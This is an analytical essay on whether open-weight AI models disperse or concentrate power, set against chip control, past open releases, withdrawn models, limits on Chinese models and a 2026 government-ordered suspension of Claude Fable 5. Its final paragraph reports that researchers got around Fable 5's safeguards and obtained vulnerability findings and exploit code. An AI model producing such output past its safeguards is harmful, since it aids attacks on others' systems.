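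Amodei replied on X on August 15 that this was a false choice. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulations are, mainly because of the scaling laws. He said open weights "do help some" but are nowhere near enough, because they "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips". By this he meant roughly the leading AI companies, and perhaps the hardware makers too.

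Some accounts of the post made it sound more absolute than it was. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported Amodei as saying that open models "merely" shift power, leaving out his "somewhat". TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder, reported that he denied open models disperse power at all. Less than three weeks earlier, in the statement Anthropic published, he had agreed that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

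Amodei would rather limit concentrated power through institutions. He compared good regulation to the courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He also said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. California's AI safety law SB 53, which the company supported, exempts developers below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic is one of the companies with the most computing power, so his diagnosis, if correct, is a reason to want outside limits on Anthropic.

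David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, answered that advanced AI is "too powerful to centralize". He said a federal agency that tested models would make them wait in long queues, while China imposed no such delay. According to TechFeed, he also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains regulation and runs it mainly for its own benefit. Baker said the debate was over because almost every major company except Anthropic had signed the open-weights letter.

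None of this answers the objection about chips, because even if regulation entrenched Anthropic, free weights could still leave power with the owners of computing power. Baker's appeal to the signatories is also weak, because they include Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which sell chips or computing power. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate about open models and hidden its difficulties.

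Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more relevant reply. As TechFeed reports it, he compared AI to the printing press and the internet, which improved people's access to knowledge, and said society needs AI systems with varied values for the same reason it needs varied media. His argument is about censorship and partly survives the objection. A company that rents out chips can limit how much people use a model, but it didn't decide how the model was trained, and its customers can retrain an open model to suit themselves. Open weights can therefore preserve variety even when a few companies supply all the computing power, as long as those companies don't police what their customers run. The comparison with the printing press is imperfect, though, because people need a computer every time they use a model but can read a printed book without a press.

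### Who would pay for the next model

Free weights may also affect who can afford to train new models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that a leading company has only a short time to recover what it spent on a model before the model falls behind the frontier, competition appears and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was criticising government limits on who could use new models, since every week of delay uses up some of that time.

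A free model of nearly the same quality would shorten the period too. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that then earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until a free equivalent appears. The developer breaks even after five months. If the free model arrives after seven months, the developer profits by $400 million. If it arrives after three, the developer loses $400 million, and investors may not fund another attempt.

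If open models came to dominate, the most expensive training might be left to governments or to companies that make their money from something else, such as chips or cloud computing. The supply of free models would then depend on the companies that the objection is about, and perhaps on the state. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into government agencies that provide AI as a public good. Their product development would be run much like the national laboratories and separated from their computing operations. Such agencies might publish all their models, but they would also make the government a leading AI developer, which would worry anyone who wants open weights as protection from the government.

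Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, accepts the scaling laws but denies that they determine who holds power. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he recalls that computers in the 1960s were huge, expensive and made by companies such as IBM. Hobbyists in California wanted small, cheap ones that would free people from central control, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak argues that people can again choose to give up some efficiency and safety for autonomy. He also doubts that a society can reach a decentralised future by centralised means.

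Barak acknowledges that AI, unlike personal computing, is currently moving into ever larger data centres, and worries that concentrated power could be the default outcome. The comparison with personal computers therefore gives limited support to open weights, because the hobbyists who wanted decentralisation also needed chips that a household could afford. Barak and Amodei agree more than the public argument suggests. Both expect AI to concentrate power unless people act, and both look to institutions for part of the answer. But Barak is much more suspicious than Amodei of anyone who says that safety requires a government or a careful company to be in charge.

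### What formal models of openness assume

Economists have begun to model how open a developer chooses to be. Xu and colleagues describe a market with an established developer, a business that builds a product on its model, and a second developer that arrives later. The first developer chooses a licence fee and a degree of openness, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights. More openness makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the business uses it more, but it also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. The business also gains experience with the first model, much of which it would lose by switching.

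How open the developer should be depends on how much this experience is worth. If it is worth little, the developer can't profitably keep the customer, so it opens everything, charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer leave. If experience is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder. If it is worth a great deal, heavy use builds enough experience to keep the customer, so the developer lowers the fee and opens up more, though not completely. A developer may therefore become more open because its customers are less likely to leave.

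A rule requiring full openness can backfire in that last case. It makes the rival so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the business as a customer and raises its fee. The business then invests less in adapting the model at first, and this loss can exceed the later benefit of easier switching. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, and find that it can disappear if the business's experience carries over to the rival's model.

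Xu and colleagues' analysis suggests that subsidies can also backfire: when a government pays part of the cost of using a model, the developer in some cases raises its fee by more than the subsidy and becomes less open. This is a warning for the signatories of the open-weights letter, who want the government to widen access to computing power, although the analysis covers a subsidy for each use, not the public provision of machines.

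Their results apply only loosely to permanent release. In their market, the developer can collect a licence fee even when its model is fully open, whereas anyone can run weights published under a permissive licence without paying one. The market also has no chip owner who could raise prices in response to free models. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) leaves out chip owners too, and includes only a developer of a general model and a second player that adapts it. These economic models help explain why companies open or close their products, but they can't show whether profit and power end up with chip owners.

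Two papers from 2026 are more directly relevant to the objection. Commey describes Vinicius Santana Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* as a study of dependency and displaced risk when computing power is concentrated. Its subtitle suggests that restricting access to models may undermine the safety the restrictions are meant to protect. *Why Open Source?*, by Andjela Mladenovic, Aaron Courville and Gauthier Gidel, studies developers who choose how open to be while still racing to build a model.

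A simple example shows why computing power matters in such a race. Suppose a developer's progress equals the quality of its methods multiplied by its computing power. A large company has 10 units of computing power, a small one has 2, and both start with methods of quality 1. The small company then discovers a method twice as good. If it keeps the discovery secret, its progress is 4 and the large company's is 10. If it publishes, the large company's progress rises to 20. The small company has then given away its only advantage, although the public has better models from both.

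Commey's model can give a rough idea of how much a lack of hardware reduces the benefit of release. In the baseline, where everyone can use a released model at once, releasing it instead of restricting it adds 33 percentage points to defenders' access and 27 to that of sophisticated adversaries. An extension adds a delay between publication and use, which could represent the time it takes to obtain machines. If defenders need a year and adversaries need no time, release adds only about 12 points for defenders. A delay of about two and a half months is enough to cancel the defenders' advantage over adversaries. If the people who would otherwise gain most from free weights are the last to get chips, they may therefore end up with the smallest gain.

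### Other hosts, the threat to leave, and rented machines

Defenders of open weights can reply that customers of an open model can always change hosts. Customers who switch keep their experience with the model, because the new host runs the same weights. The kind of lock-in that Xu and colleagues describe therefore doesn't tie them to one host.

Competition among hosts keeps their profits down, but they all need chips. If most of them buy from one manufacturer, it can raise its prices, and the hosts will pass the increase on to their customers. So this reply addresses the concern about a dominant host but not the concern about a dominant chipmaker. However, a chipmaker can charge a high price or refuse to sell, but it usually has no say over how a chip is used once it has sold it, whereas a host can see which model it is serving and can stop serving it at any time.

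An open model can also help customers who never use it. In the earlier example, the closed developer could charge only $5 because customers could switch to the open model. The open model protects them less if switching is expensive. If switching costs the customer $1 a job, the closed developer can charge $6, and if it costs $5, the developer can charge the full $10. Ball's account of profit margins also implies that an open model restrains the price of older closed models more than the price of the newest.

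A single customer can credibly threaten to leave because it needs only a small part of the world's spare computing power. The threat is weaker if all customers have to leave at once. Suppose a leading provider closes most of its accounts, and other companies have enough spare machines for a tenth of the work. Most customers would have nowhere to run a model, even if they had saved the weights. They could recover faster if the provider had rented its machines from a cloud company, which could rent them to someone else. If the provider owned the machines, it could leave them idle or use them itself. Open models are therefore a better defence against gradual price rises than against a sudden withdrawal by a company that owns much of the hardware.

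A small company can rent accelerators for an afternoon to run a large open model, without having to buy them. But the owner of the accelerators can end the rental. The company's ability to move its weights to another cloud provider then depends on how many providers have spare machines and whether one government can give orders to all of them.

Konwinski, who wants AI to be widely distributed, compares it to railways, telecommunications and electricity. In those industries, the owners of the tracks and wires held much of the power. Publishing the design of a locomotive would have done little for a farmer with only one railway nearby. Governments often limited that power by requiring the owners to serve all customers on fair terms, or by taking over the networks. A similar requirement for cloud companies to serve all customers fairly would help people who hold open weights but own no data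 centre, although a later government could repeal it.

### Chips can be seized, rationed or denied

A more serious problem for defenders of open release is that chips are easier to control than released weights. People can copy weights without depriving anyone of them, but two people can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large clusters need buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide. A government can block chip exports, ration supplies or send officers to a data centre.

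Amodei's proposal to keep advanced chips out of China relies on this. In his July statement he wrote that China can make only a limited number of chips and can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If withholding chips can hold back a country as rich as China, it should hold back a small company or a group of dissidents much more easily. Amodei wants democracies to have this power, but any government that controls the chips could use it against its own citizens.

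Access to chips can also change with policy. Commey cites official documents including an American decision in May 2025 to rescind a rule on AI exports, a revised policy on chip licences in January 2026, and new guidance on enforcement in May 2026. A foreign company that downloaded a model before these changes still has it, but couldn't have known how many chips it would later be allowed to buy. Britain's response to its dependence on American AI also suggests that models alone aren't enough. Kahn reports that the government is studying the damage Britain would suffer if it lost access to the best models, and that its remedies include a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware.

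Chip controls have proved leaky, however, and Amodei describes chip smuggling to China as rampant. He also says that distillation, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch, can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, and that many of the companies involved publish their weights. This is evidence against the crudest form of the objection, that whoever has the most chips will leave everyone else far behind. But on Amodei's account these companies keep up partly by learning from the leaders' models. If the leaders cut off access to those models, the companies might fall further behind, and chips would matter more than they appear to now.

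Chips that people already own are also hard to take away. If a government banned all chip sales, millions of laptops and graphics cards would keep working until they wore out, and someone running a small model on their own laptop could continue for years. But a hospital running a large open model on rented accelerators could lose the use of it in a day, even with the weights on its own disks.

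## What earlier open releases did to monopoly

Long before AI models existed, people published the human genome, an encryption program and a good deal of commercial software partly to stop anyone from controlling them. How much these releases weakened anyone's control depended largely on whether users still needed something else that was scarce, as users of open weights need chips.

### The human genome

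The Human Genome Project was a public effort, begun in 1990, to read the full sequence of human DNA. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new data on an open website within 24 hours. American policy had allowed six months. The stated aim of these Bermuda Principles was to encourage research, though the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg has argued that they were also meant to discourage gene patents.

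In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to the results. The public project then moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public laboratories continued until April 2003.

For up to two years, Celera had the only sequences of 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. Academics could use them free for non-commercial research, but Celera banned redistribution and made anyone developing a product negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access. They knew the same genes would be public by 2003, but according to Celera's founder, Craig Venter, they didn't want to wait.

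Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how this short period of private control affected later research. For each gene, she counted the papers published from 2001 to 2009 that investigated its links to a disease or other trait. She also checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test for the gene in 2009. Celera's genes had 1.2 papers each on average, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a test, compared with 5.4% of the others. If Celera's genes had matched the rest, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

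These raw differences probably overstate the effect. Part of the public project had targeted medically important genes first, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the estimated loss fell to 20–30%. She also followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased in the first year after they became public.

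Heidi Williams's most careful comparison used only Celera's genes. The public laboratories re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups soon had similar rates of new papers per year, but scientists continued to know less about the genes that became public later. The data fit the idea that an extra year of private control permanently set back research on a gene by a year.

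Once a public laboratory had posted a gene, Celera could no longer charge for it. But this permanent protection covered only the genes already posted. Celera lost its exclusivity on the rest because the public laboratories kept sequencing until they had posted those too. Williams cautions that her results don't show whether the world would have been better off without Celera, since the company may have sped up sequencing overall.

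### Forks of Terraform and Redis

A company that publishes software under an open licence can't take back code it has already released, but it can often put later versions under stricter terms. Users who object can start a fork. Foster (2024) studied hard forks in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*. In a hard fork, a new group takes the existing code, develops it under its own rules and often competes with the original.

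Terraform is a program that engineers use to set up and manage cloud computing systems. Its maker, HashiCorp, published it under an open licence until August 2023, when it announced that competitors could not build on future releases. HashiCorp said it spent tens of millions of dollars a year developing its open products while some other vendors profited without contributing much. Those vendors could keep using the old code but would get no new features, bug fixes or security patches.

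Within weeks, companies that relied on Terraform had forked the last openly licensed code. They named the fork OpenTofu and placed it under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. At the launch, the Linux Foundation (2023) announced a commitment of at least 18 full-time developers for at least five years. Half a year later, LeanerCloud News' *Current OpenTofu contributors vs. pledged FTEs* found only about five people actively contributing.

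Foster's figures for the whole first year are less bleak. She found 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations, none of whom had worked on Terraform before. Together they made 540 changes to the code, a third as many as HashiCorp's regular contributors made to Terraform in almost the same period. One company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new lines.

This was enough for the fork to survive. By March 2026 people had downloaded OpenTofu more than 10 million times, according to CNCF's *OpenTofu Day 2024* (2026). Scalr, which helped start the fork, lists in *OpenTofu vs Terraform* several features that OpenTofu had and Terraform still lacked in November 2026, and some that only Terraform offered.

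HashiCorp also controlled the Terraform Registry, a directory of add-ons that users needed alongside the code. The add-ons, mostly written by other people, connect Terraform to outside services. TechTarget's *Terraform Registry TOS change stokes open source ire* reported that HashiCorp changed the registry's terms so that people could download from it only for use with HashiCorp's own Terraform.

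HashiCorp had closed its directory of add-ons, so the fork's developers had to build a replacement, which now covers more than 4,000 connectors and 20,000 ready-made configurations. HashiCorp didn't control the add-ons themselves. OpenTofu says the replacement was feasible because the add-ons were on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and because the hosting company Cloudflare let the project run the new registry almost free.

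The second fork came from Redis, a database that keeps data in a computer's memory so that programs can reach it quickly. In 2018 the company behind it said that Redis would always keep its open licence, but in March 2024 it broke that promise and moved future versions to a more restrictive licence. The company couldn't recall the code it had already released, and eight days later developers used that code to start a fork called Valkey.

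Valkey had a much easier start than OpenTofu. Foster found that regular contributors from outside the company had made 54% of the changes to Redis in the year before the switch. They left after the switch. Of Valkey's 29 regular contributors in its first six months, 18 had previously worked on Redis, and their employers included Amazon, Google and Huawei.

The fork needed more than skilled developers. Two other forks of Redis, KeyDB and Redict, were available. The Stack's *Valkey's now seeing 1m container pulls a week* attributes Valkey's success over them to support from large companies, especially cloud providers, which could pay developers and offer Valkey to their existing customers. AWS's *Valkey turns two* counts more than ten services that run Valkey for customers, including Amazon's own.

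In May 2025, Redis added an open licence again. Its chief executive wrote in Trollope (2025), *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, that the 2024 licence change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now had to maintain their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community.

The fork took away Redis's power to dictate terms to the cloud companies, which were already much larger than Redis. It gave users a choice of hosts, but it also benefited the hosts. Amodei makes a similar claim about open weights, that they shift power somewhat towards whoever has the most computing power.

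Successful forks are also uncommon. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to more restrictive licences since 2018, and only five lasting forks, two of which Amazon started. Some users of the other projects may have been content with the new terms, but the right to start a fork doesn't ensure that anyone will pay to maintain one.

### Android

Google publishes the core code of Android, its operating system for phones, and any manufacturer can copy and change it. But most people also want Google's app store, the Play Store, which is not open source. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had used its control of the store and other apps to protect its dominance in internet search, which earns it money from advertising.

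The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds of agreement to which the Commission objected. To get the Play Store, manufacturers had to install Google's search app and Chrome browser. To get the Play Store and the search app, they also had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google had not approved. Google also shared advertising revenue with some manufacturers and phone networks on condition that they did not install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

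The promise about unapproved versions was aimed at forks. A manufacturer had the right to build a phone on its own version of Android, but it could then lose the Play Store on all its other phones, and few companies would risk an established business to test a new operating system.

The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court overturned the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, but upheld most of the rest. The Court of Justice rejected Google's appeal on July 2, 2026. It accepted that people tend to stick with the apps already on their phones, and that the agreements against unapproved versions were liable to limit the market for those versions.

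Security Affairs' *Europe Confirms Record €4.1B Penalty Against Google for Android Practices* quotes Google's response that Android had given people more choice and enabled thousands of manufacturers to make affordable phones. That can be true alongside the finding against Google, because open code let many companies make phones without writing an operating system, while Google's agreements kept them dependent on its apps. The permanence of the code didn't help them escape that dependence. They needed a competition authority to act, and the final ruling came eight years after its decision.

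### PGP encryption

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is the closest historical parallel to the political case for open weights, because Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released it to get ahead of a law. He was writing the program in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. When then-Senator Joe Biden introduced a bill with a provision that seemed to threaten private communication, Zimmermann dropped his plans to build a business around PGP and gave it away. He told the Internet Hall of Fame that "we knew we had to change the facts on the ground". Biden later removed the provision, according to Tailored Access' *Looking Back at the Start of the Crypto Wars*.

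The program spread quickly. In *PGP Marks 10 Year Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls sending it to two friends, who posted it on Peacenet, a network that political activists used around the world, and on Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. Volunteers then helped him improve it. The second version, released in September 1992, was available in ten languages and ran on several kinds of ordinary computer.

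The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It put Zimmermann under criminal investigation for three years. He believes the publicity made PGP more popular. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records that prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why and warned against drawing conclusions about policy. One of them stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

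The export restrictions lasted until 2000, nine years after PGP's first release. Zimmermann credits PGP with starting the dispute that ended them. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* gives more weight to policymakers' conclusion that strong encryption was good for the economy, internet security and civil liberties. The two explanations are compatible, since PGP could show that the controls weren't working while businesses gave the government a reason to abandon them.

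Publication kept the government from recalling PGP, but it didn't protect Zimmermann from years of legal danger or guarantee that anyone would maintain the original product. Network Associates, a security company, bought his firm in the late 1990s, and *A New Era for PGP* (Fisher, 2003) reports his complaint that the company all but shelved the program. By 2001, however, a dozen companies were developing products that used OpenPGP, the open standard based on PGP, so users no longer depended on one owner.

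### What users still needed after release

The table compares the releases by what people needed in order to benefit from them.

| Release | What users also needed | Who could supply it | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome data | Laboratories and researchers | Many universities and companies | Celera could charge only for genes that weren't yet public |
| Terraform code | Developers and a registry of add-ons | A handful of small companies, with donated hosting | HashiCorp faced a lasting competitor |
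| Redis code | Developers and hosting | Mostly large cloud companies, which backed the fork | Redis lost control, and cloud companies kept or gained power |
| Android code | A popular app store | Mainly Google | Google kept control of apps and search |
| PGP | An ordinary computer and correspondents who used PGP | Almost anyone | The government could not contain the program |

Open release weakened control most where the other things people needed were cheap or widely available. It helped Android users least, where one company controlled the part missing from the release and set conditions on its use. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often open release succeeds.

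A small AI model that runs on a laptop is much like PGP, since its owner needs no further permission or service to use it. A large model that runs on rented accelerators is more like Redis, because customers need a host but can choose which one. It could become more like Android if a few cloud companies rented scarce accelerators only to customers who agreed not to use certain models. Competition among those companies would make such conditions harder to impose.

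Android also shows that a complement doesn't have to be physically scarce, since Google could have given every manufacturer the Play Store at almost no extra cost. The store was hard to replace because a rival would have needed both app developers and users, and each group had little reason to come without the other. HashiCorp's registry was much easier to replace because its contents were already public elsewhere. Chips differ from both because copying a directory or signing up app developers won't produce more of them.

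### The cost of the next version

The comparison with AI fails most clearly when people need a better version than the one they have. The genome project had a natural end, and its results don't go out of date the way AI models do.

Encryption and business software need updates, but these cost far less than developing a leading AI model, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP in months, with no company behind him. OpenTofu's supporters pledged 18 full-time developers. Assuming, for illustration, that each one cost $250,000 a year, the total would be $4.5 million a year.

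Software developers can also divide the work into small pieces. A volunteer can fix one bug in Valkey, and everyone who installs the next version benefits. People can improve an open-weight model this way too, but hundreds of these improvements don't add up to a new model trained from scratch with far more computing power.

A software fork begins with the source code, which developers can read and rewrite. The team behind OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, had never worked on Terraform but learned to maintain it from the published code. A group that took over an abandoned open-weight model would usually not have the training data or training code to learn from.

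Cloud companies paid for much of Valkey because they sold services that depended on it, and they might pay for successors to open-weight AI models for the same reason. Public funding, which supported the genome project, is another possibility. But the project's sponsors could stop paying for sequencing once the genome was complete, whereas a public programme for open AI models would have to pay for one expensive model after another for as long as private companies kept improving theirs.

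## What happened when released weights or hosted access were withdrawn

PGP's history suggests that published software is hard to suppress. Events since 2023 have tested whether the same is true of AI models. Developers have tried to withdraw weights already in circulation, governments have restricted Chinese models, and providers have cut customers off from models that existed only on their own servers.

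### Three models that developers tried to withdraw

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of a central site. Meta responded with takedown notices under American copyright law. GitHub removed llama-dl, a script for downloading the weights, and some copies disappeared from Hugging Face. But no single company ran the torrent, so it kept working, and a converted copy stayed on Hugging Face for months. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop.

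However, the people who held leaked copies had no licence from Meta, which a student could ignore but a company that wanted to sell a product could not. So although anyone could easily get the leaked weights, the company Together and several research groups started RedPajama in April 2023, a project to recreate LLaMA's training data so that others could train a similar model and use it commercially. Meta removed much of the need for this in July, when it published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

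The company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from written descriptions, on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied computing power for the project, asked Hugging Face to remove the model and then dropped the request. In August 2024 Runway deleted the model, along with everything else on its Hugging Face page, and gave no public explanation. Many programs fetched the model automatically from Runway's address, and they failed on machines that didn't have a saved copy. Users put up mirrors within days, and developers pointed their programs to the new addresses.

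In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, included links to images of child sexual abuse. The Observatory recommended that sites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway never said whether the report was why it deleted the model, and the deletion did little to reduce the number of copies in use.

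A team of Microsoft researchers released two versions of WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, promised a third, and took both down about a day later. They said they had forgotten a required test for toxic output and would republish the models after running it, but they never republished them. People who had already downloaded the files reposted both versions almost at once, and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, kept offering the larger one. The third version was never released, so no one outside Microsoft had a copy to repost.

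Defenders of open release can cite all three cases as evidence that copies last. Critics can reply that WizardLM-2 survived even though its makers had not finished testing it. All three models also had eager users who had saved copies. A developer who deletes a model with 40 downloads may well remove it from circulation, and the deletion would go unreported.

### What a licence lets a developer take back

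Removing a model from a website doesn't end the licence for people who already have the model. The licence's terms determine whether the developer can end it.

| Licence | Example | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | WizardLM-2 | Not at will. The copyright licence is irrevocable, but holders who bring a patent suit over the model lose their patent licence. |
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | It has no clause on revocation. |
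| OpenRAIL-M | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Not at will. Holders must observe limits on use and make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Llama 3.1 | Yes, if the holder breaks its terms. The holder must then stop using the model and delete it. |

People could therefore lawfully repost WizardLM-2 even though the team no longer wanted it online. It is less certain whether permission under the MIT licence can be revoked, because the licence doesn't mention revocation. American courts have sometimes let owners revoke permission they gave for free, but a company that had built a product on a model in good faith would have a strong defence.

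The Llama licence gives Meta more power on paper. If Meta ended a bank's licence for a breach, the bank's lawyers would probably insist that it delete the model. Someone running the same model at home might never hear from Meta. So the people most likely to lose a model this way are those who use it openly and have something to lose.

Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, because copyright protects human expression and a computer sets the weights automatically during training. If courts decide that it doesn't apply, a licence could still bind the people who agreed to it as a contract, but Meta would have had a weak claim against anyone else who passed LLaMA around. This uncertainty has mattered little to hosting sites, which find it easier to remove a file than to argue about who owns it.

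None of these licences protects a holder from the state. A legislature can forbid the use of a model whatever its developer has permitted.

### National limits on DeepSeek

Most people use DeepSeek through an app or website that runs on the company's servers, and most national restrictions have applied to that service. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. South Korea halted new downloads of the app in February and let them resume in April. Taiwan and Australia barred government bodies from using the company's services. None of these measures required private holders to delete R1's weights, and people in all four countries could still run the model on their own machines.

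Some companies made the same distinction. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, partly because of where their data would go. Meanwhile, Microsoft was offering R1 to customers on its own cloud. Because the weights were public, those customers could use the model without trusting DeepSeek with their data.

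This success depended on what the governments feared. Running the model locally removes the worry that data will reach China. But a government that objects to the model's abilities, its hidden biases or the way its developer trained it has no reason to restrict only the app.

### The American debate over Chinese models

The United States has considered going further. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials discussed three measures in 2025. The Commerce Department could add Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign firms on security grounds. Security agencies could publish a warning that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Or the president could order American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any resulting breach.

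An interagency panel later approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, June 2026). The launch of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American language models in Chinese systems and that the government could sanction the companies responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Huang replied two days later that American firms should be free to use Chinese models.

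The government had seven days to act before copies spread. Axios reported the revived push on July 20, and Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, according to Lawfare. In between, the United States could have threatened penalties against Moonshot or sites that planned to host the weights. But by then the administration had begun to separate its complaint about copying from its policy on open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported on July 24 that the administration was defending open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy from Anthropic.

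In August the White House completed a framework for cooperating with developers before they release advanced models. It does not plan to publish the document, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly states that it places no restrictions on open models after their release. Someone quoted in the article said that separate negotiations over restricting the use of Chinese models were continuing.

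By mid-October the government had neither listed the Chinese companies over distillation nor barred their models from the commercial market, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress was considering much narrower limits on the government's own purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and seven other Chinese companies.

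The defence bill would also cover "derivative models", which include those made by retraining, compressing, merging or distilling a restricted model. Perplexity's retrained R1 would presumably count. Open weights are useful largely because companies can modify them, but under the bill a company could change almost everything about a Chinese model and still be unable to sell the result to the Pentagon. Zhou expects some contractors to avoid Chinese models altogether, even for private customers, because keeping two versions of a product is troublesome.

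### What a ban could reach

Hosting is the easiest target for a ban because a few companies run the best-known download sites and clouds, and these companies are easy to locate and fine and usually obey the law. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, argues that bad actors would need such services to obtain or run a dangerous model, so a ban would be worth having even if some people evaded it. The essay compares this to gun control, which can save lives without disarming every criminal. The argument is strongest for very large models, which few people can run at home, and weaker for small ones. The LLaMA torrent also shows that people can get weights without Hugging Face.

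Business use is almost as exposed. A company that runs a forbidden model leaves traces in contracts, invoices and security audits, and any employee can report it. Even without a ban, liability for breaches might be enough to make most large hosts drop the model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce, since companies can download the weights and run them on private machines. That may be true of a determined user, but most companies don't want to break the law.

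The Entity List formally restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it. A source told Axios that a listing would effectively cut off American access unless a company had a licence, but American companies have kept using Z.ai's open-weight models since the Commerce Department listed the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025. Financial sanctions would be harsher because they generally forbid Americans to do any business with the target, but it is unclear how they would apply to a free file that somebody else had copied.

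Possession is the hardest to police. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and many commentators thought this would make downloading DeepSeek's models a crime. The bill did not become law. Enforcing such a law would mean searching private computers, unless chips could one day check what they were running. The law could also violate the right to free speech. An American appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, that source code is protected speech, but this has not been tested for weights.

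A ban could therefore remove a model from most of the economy even if copies survived. Someone with a copy on a laptop would keep it, while hospitals, banks and schools would switch to something else.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was only for selected partners who defended computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees who were foreign nationals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply by shutting off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot.

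*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance with the order at roughly 90 minutes. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came a little before 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

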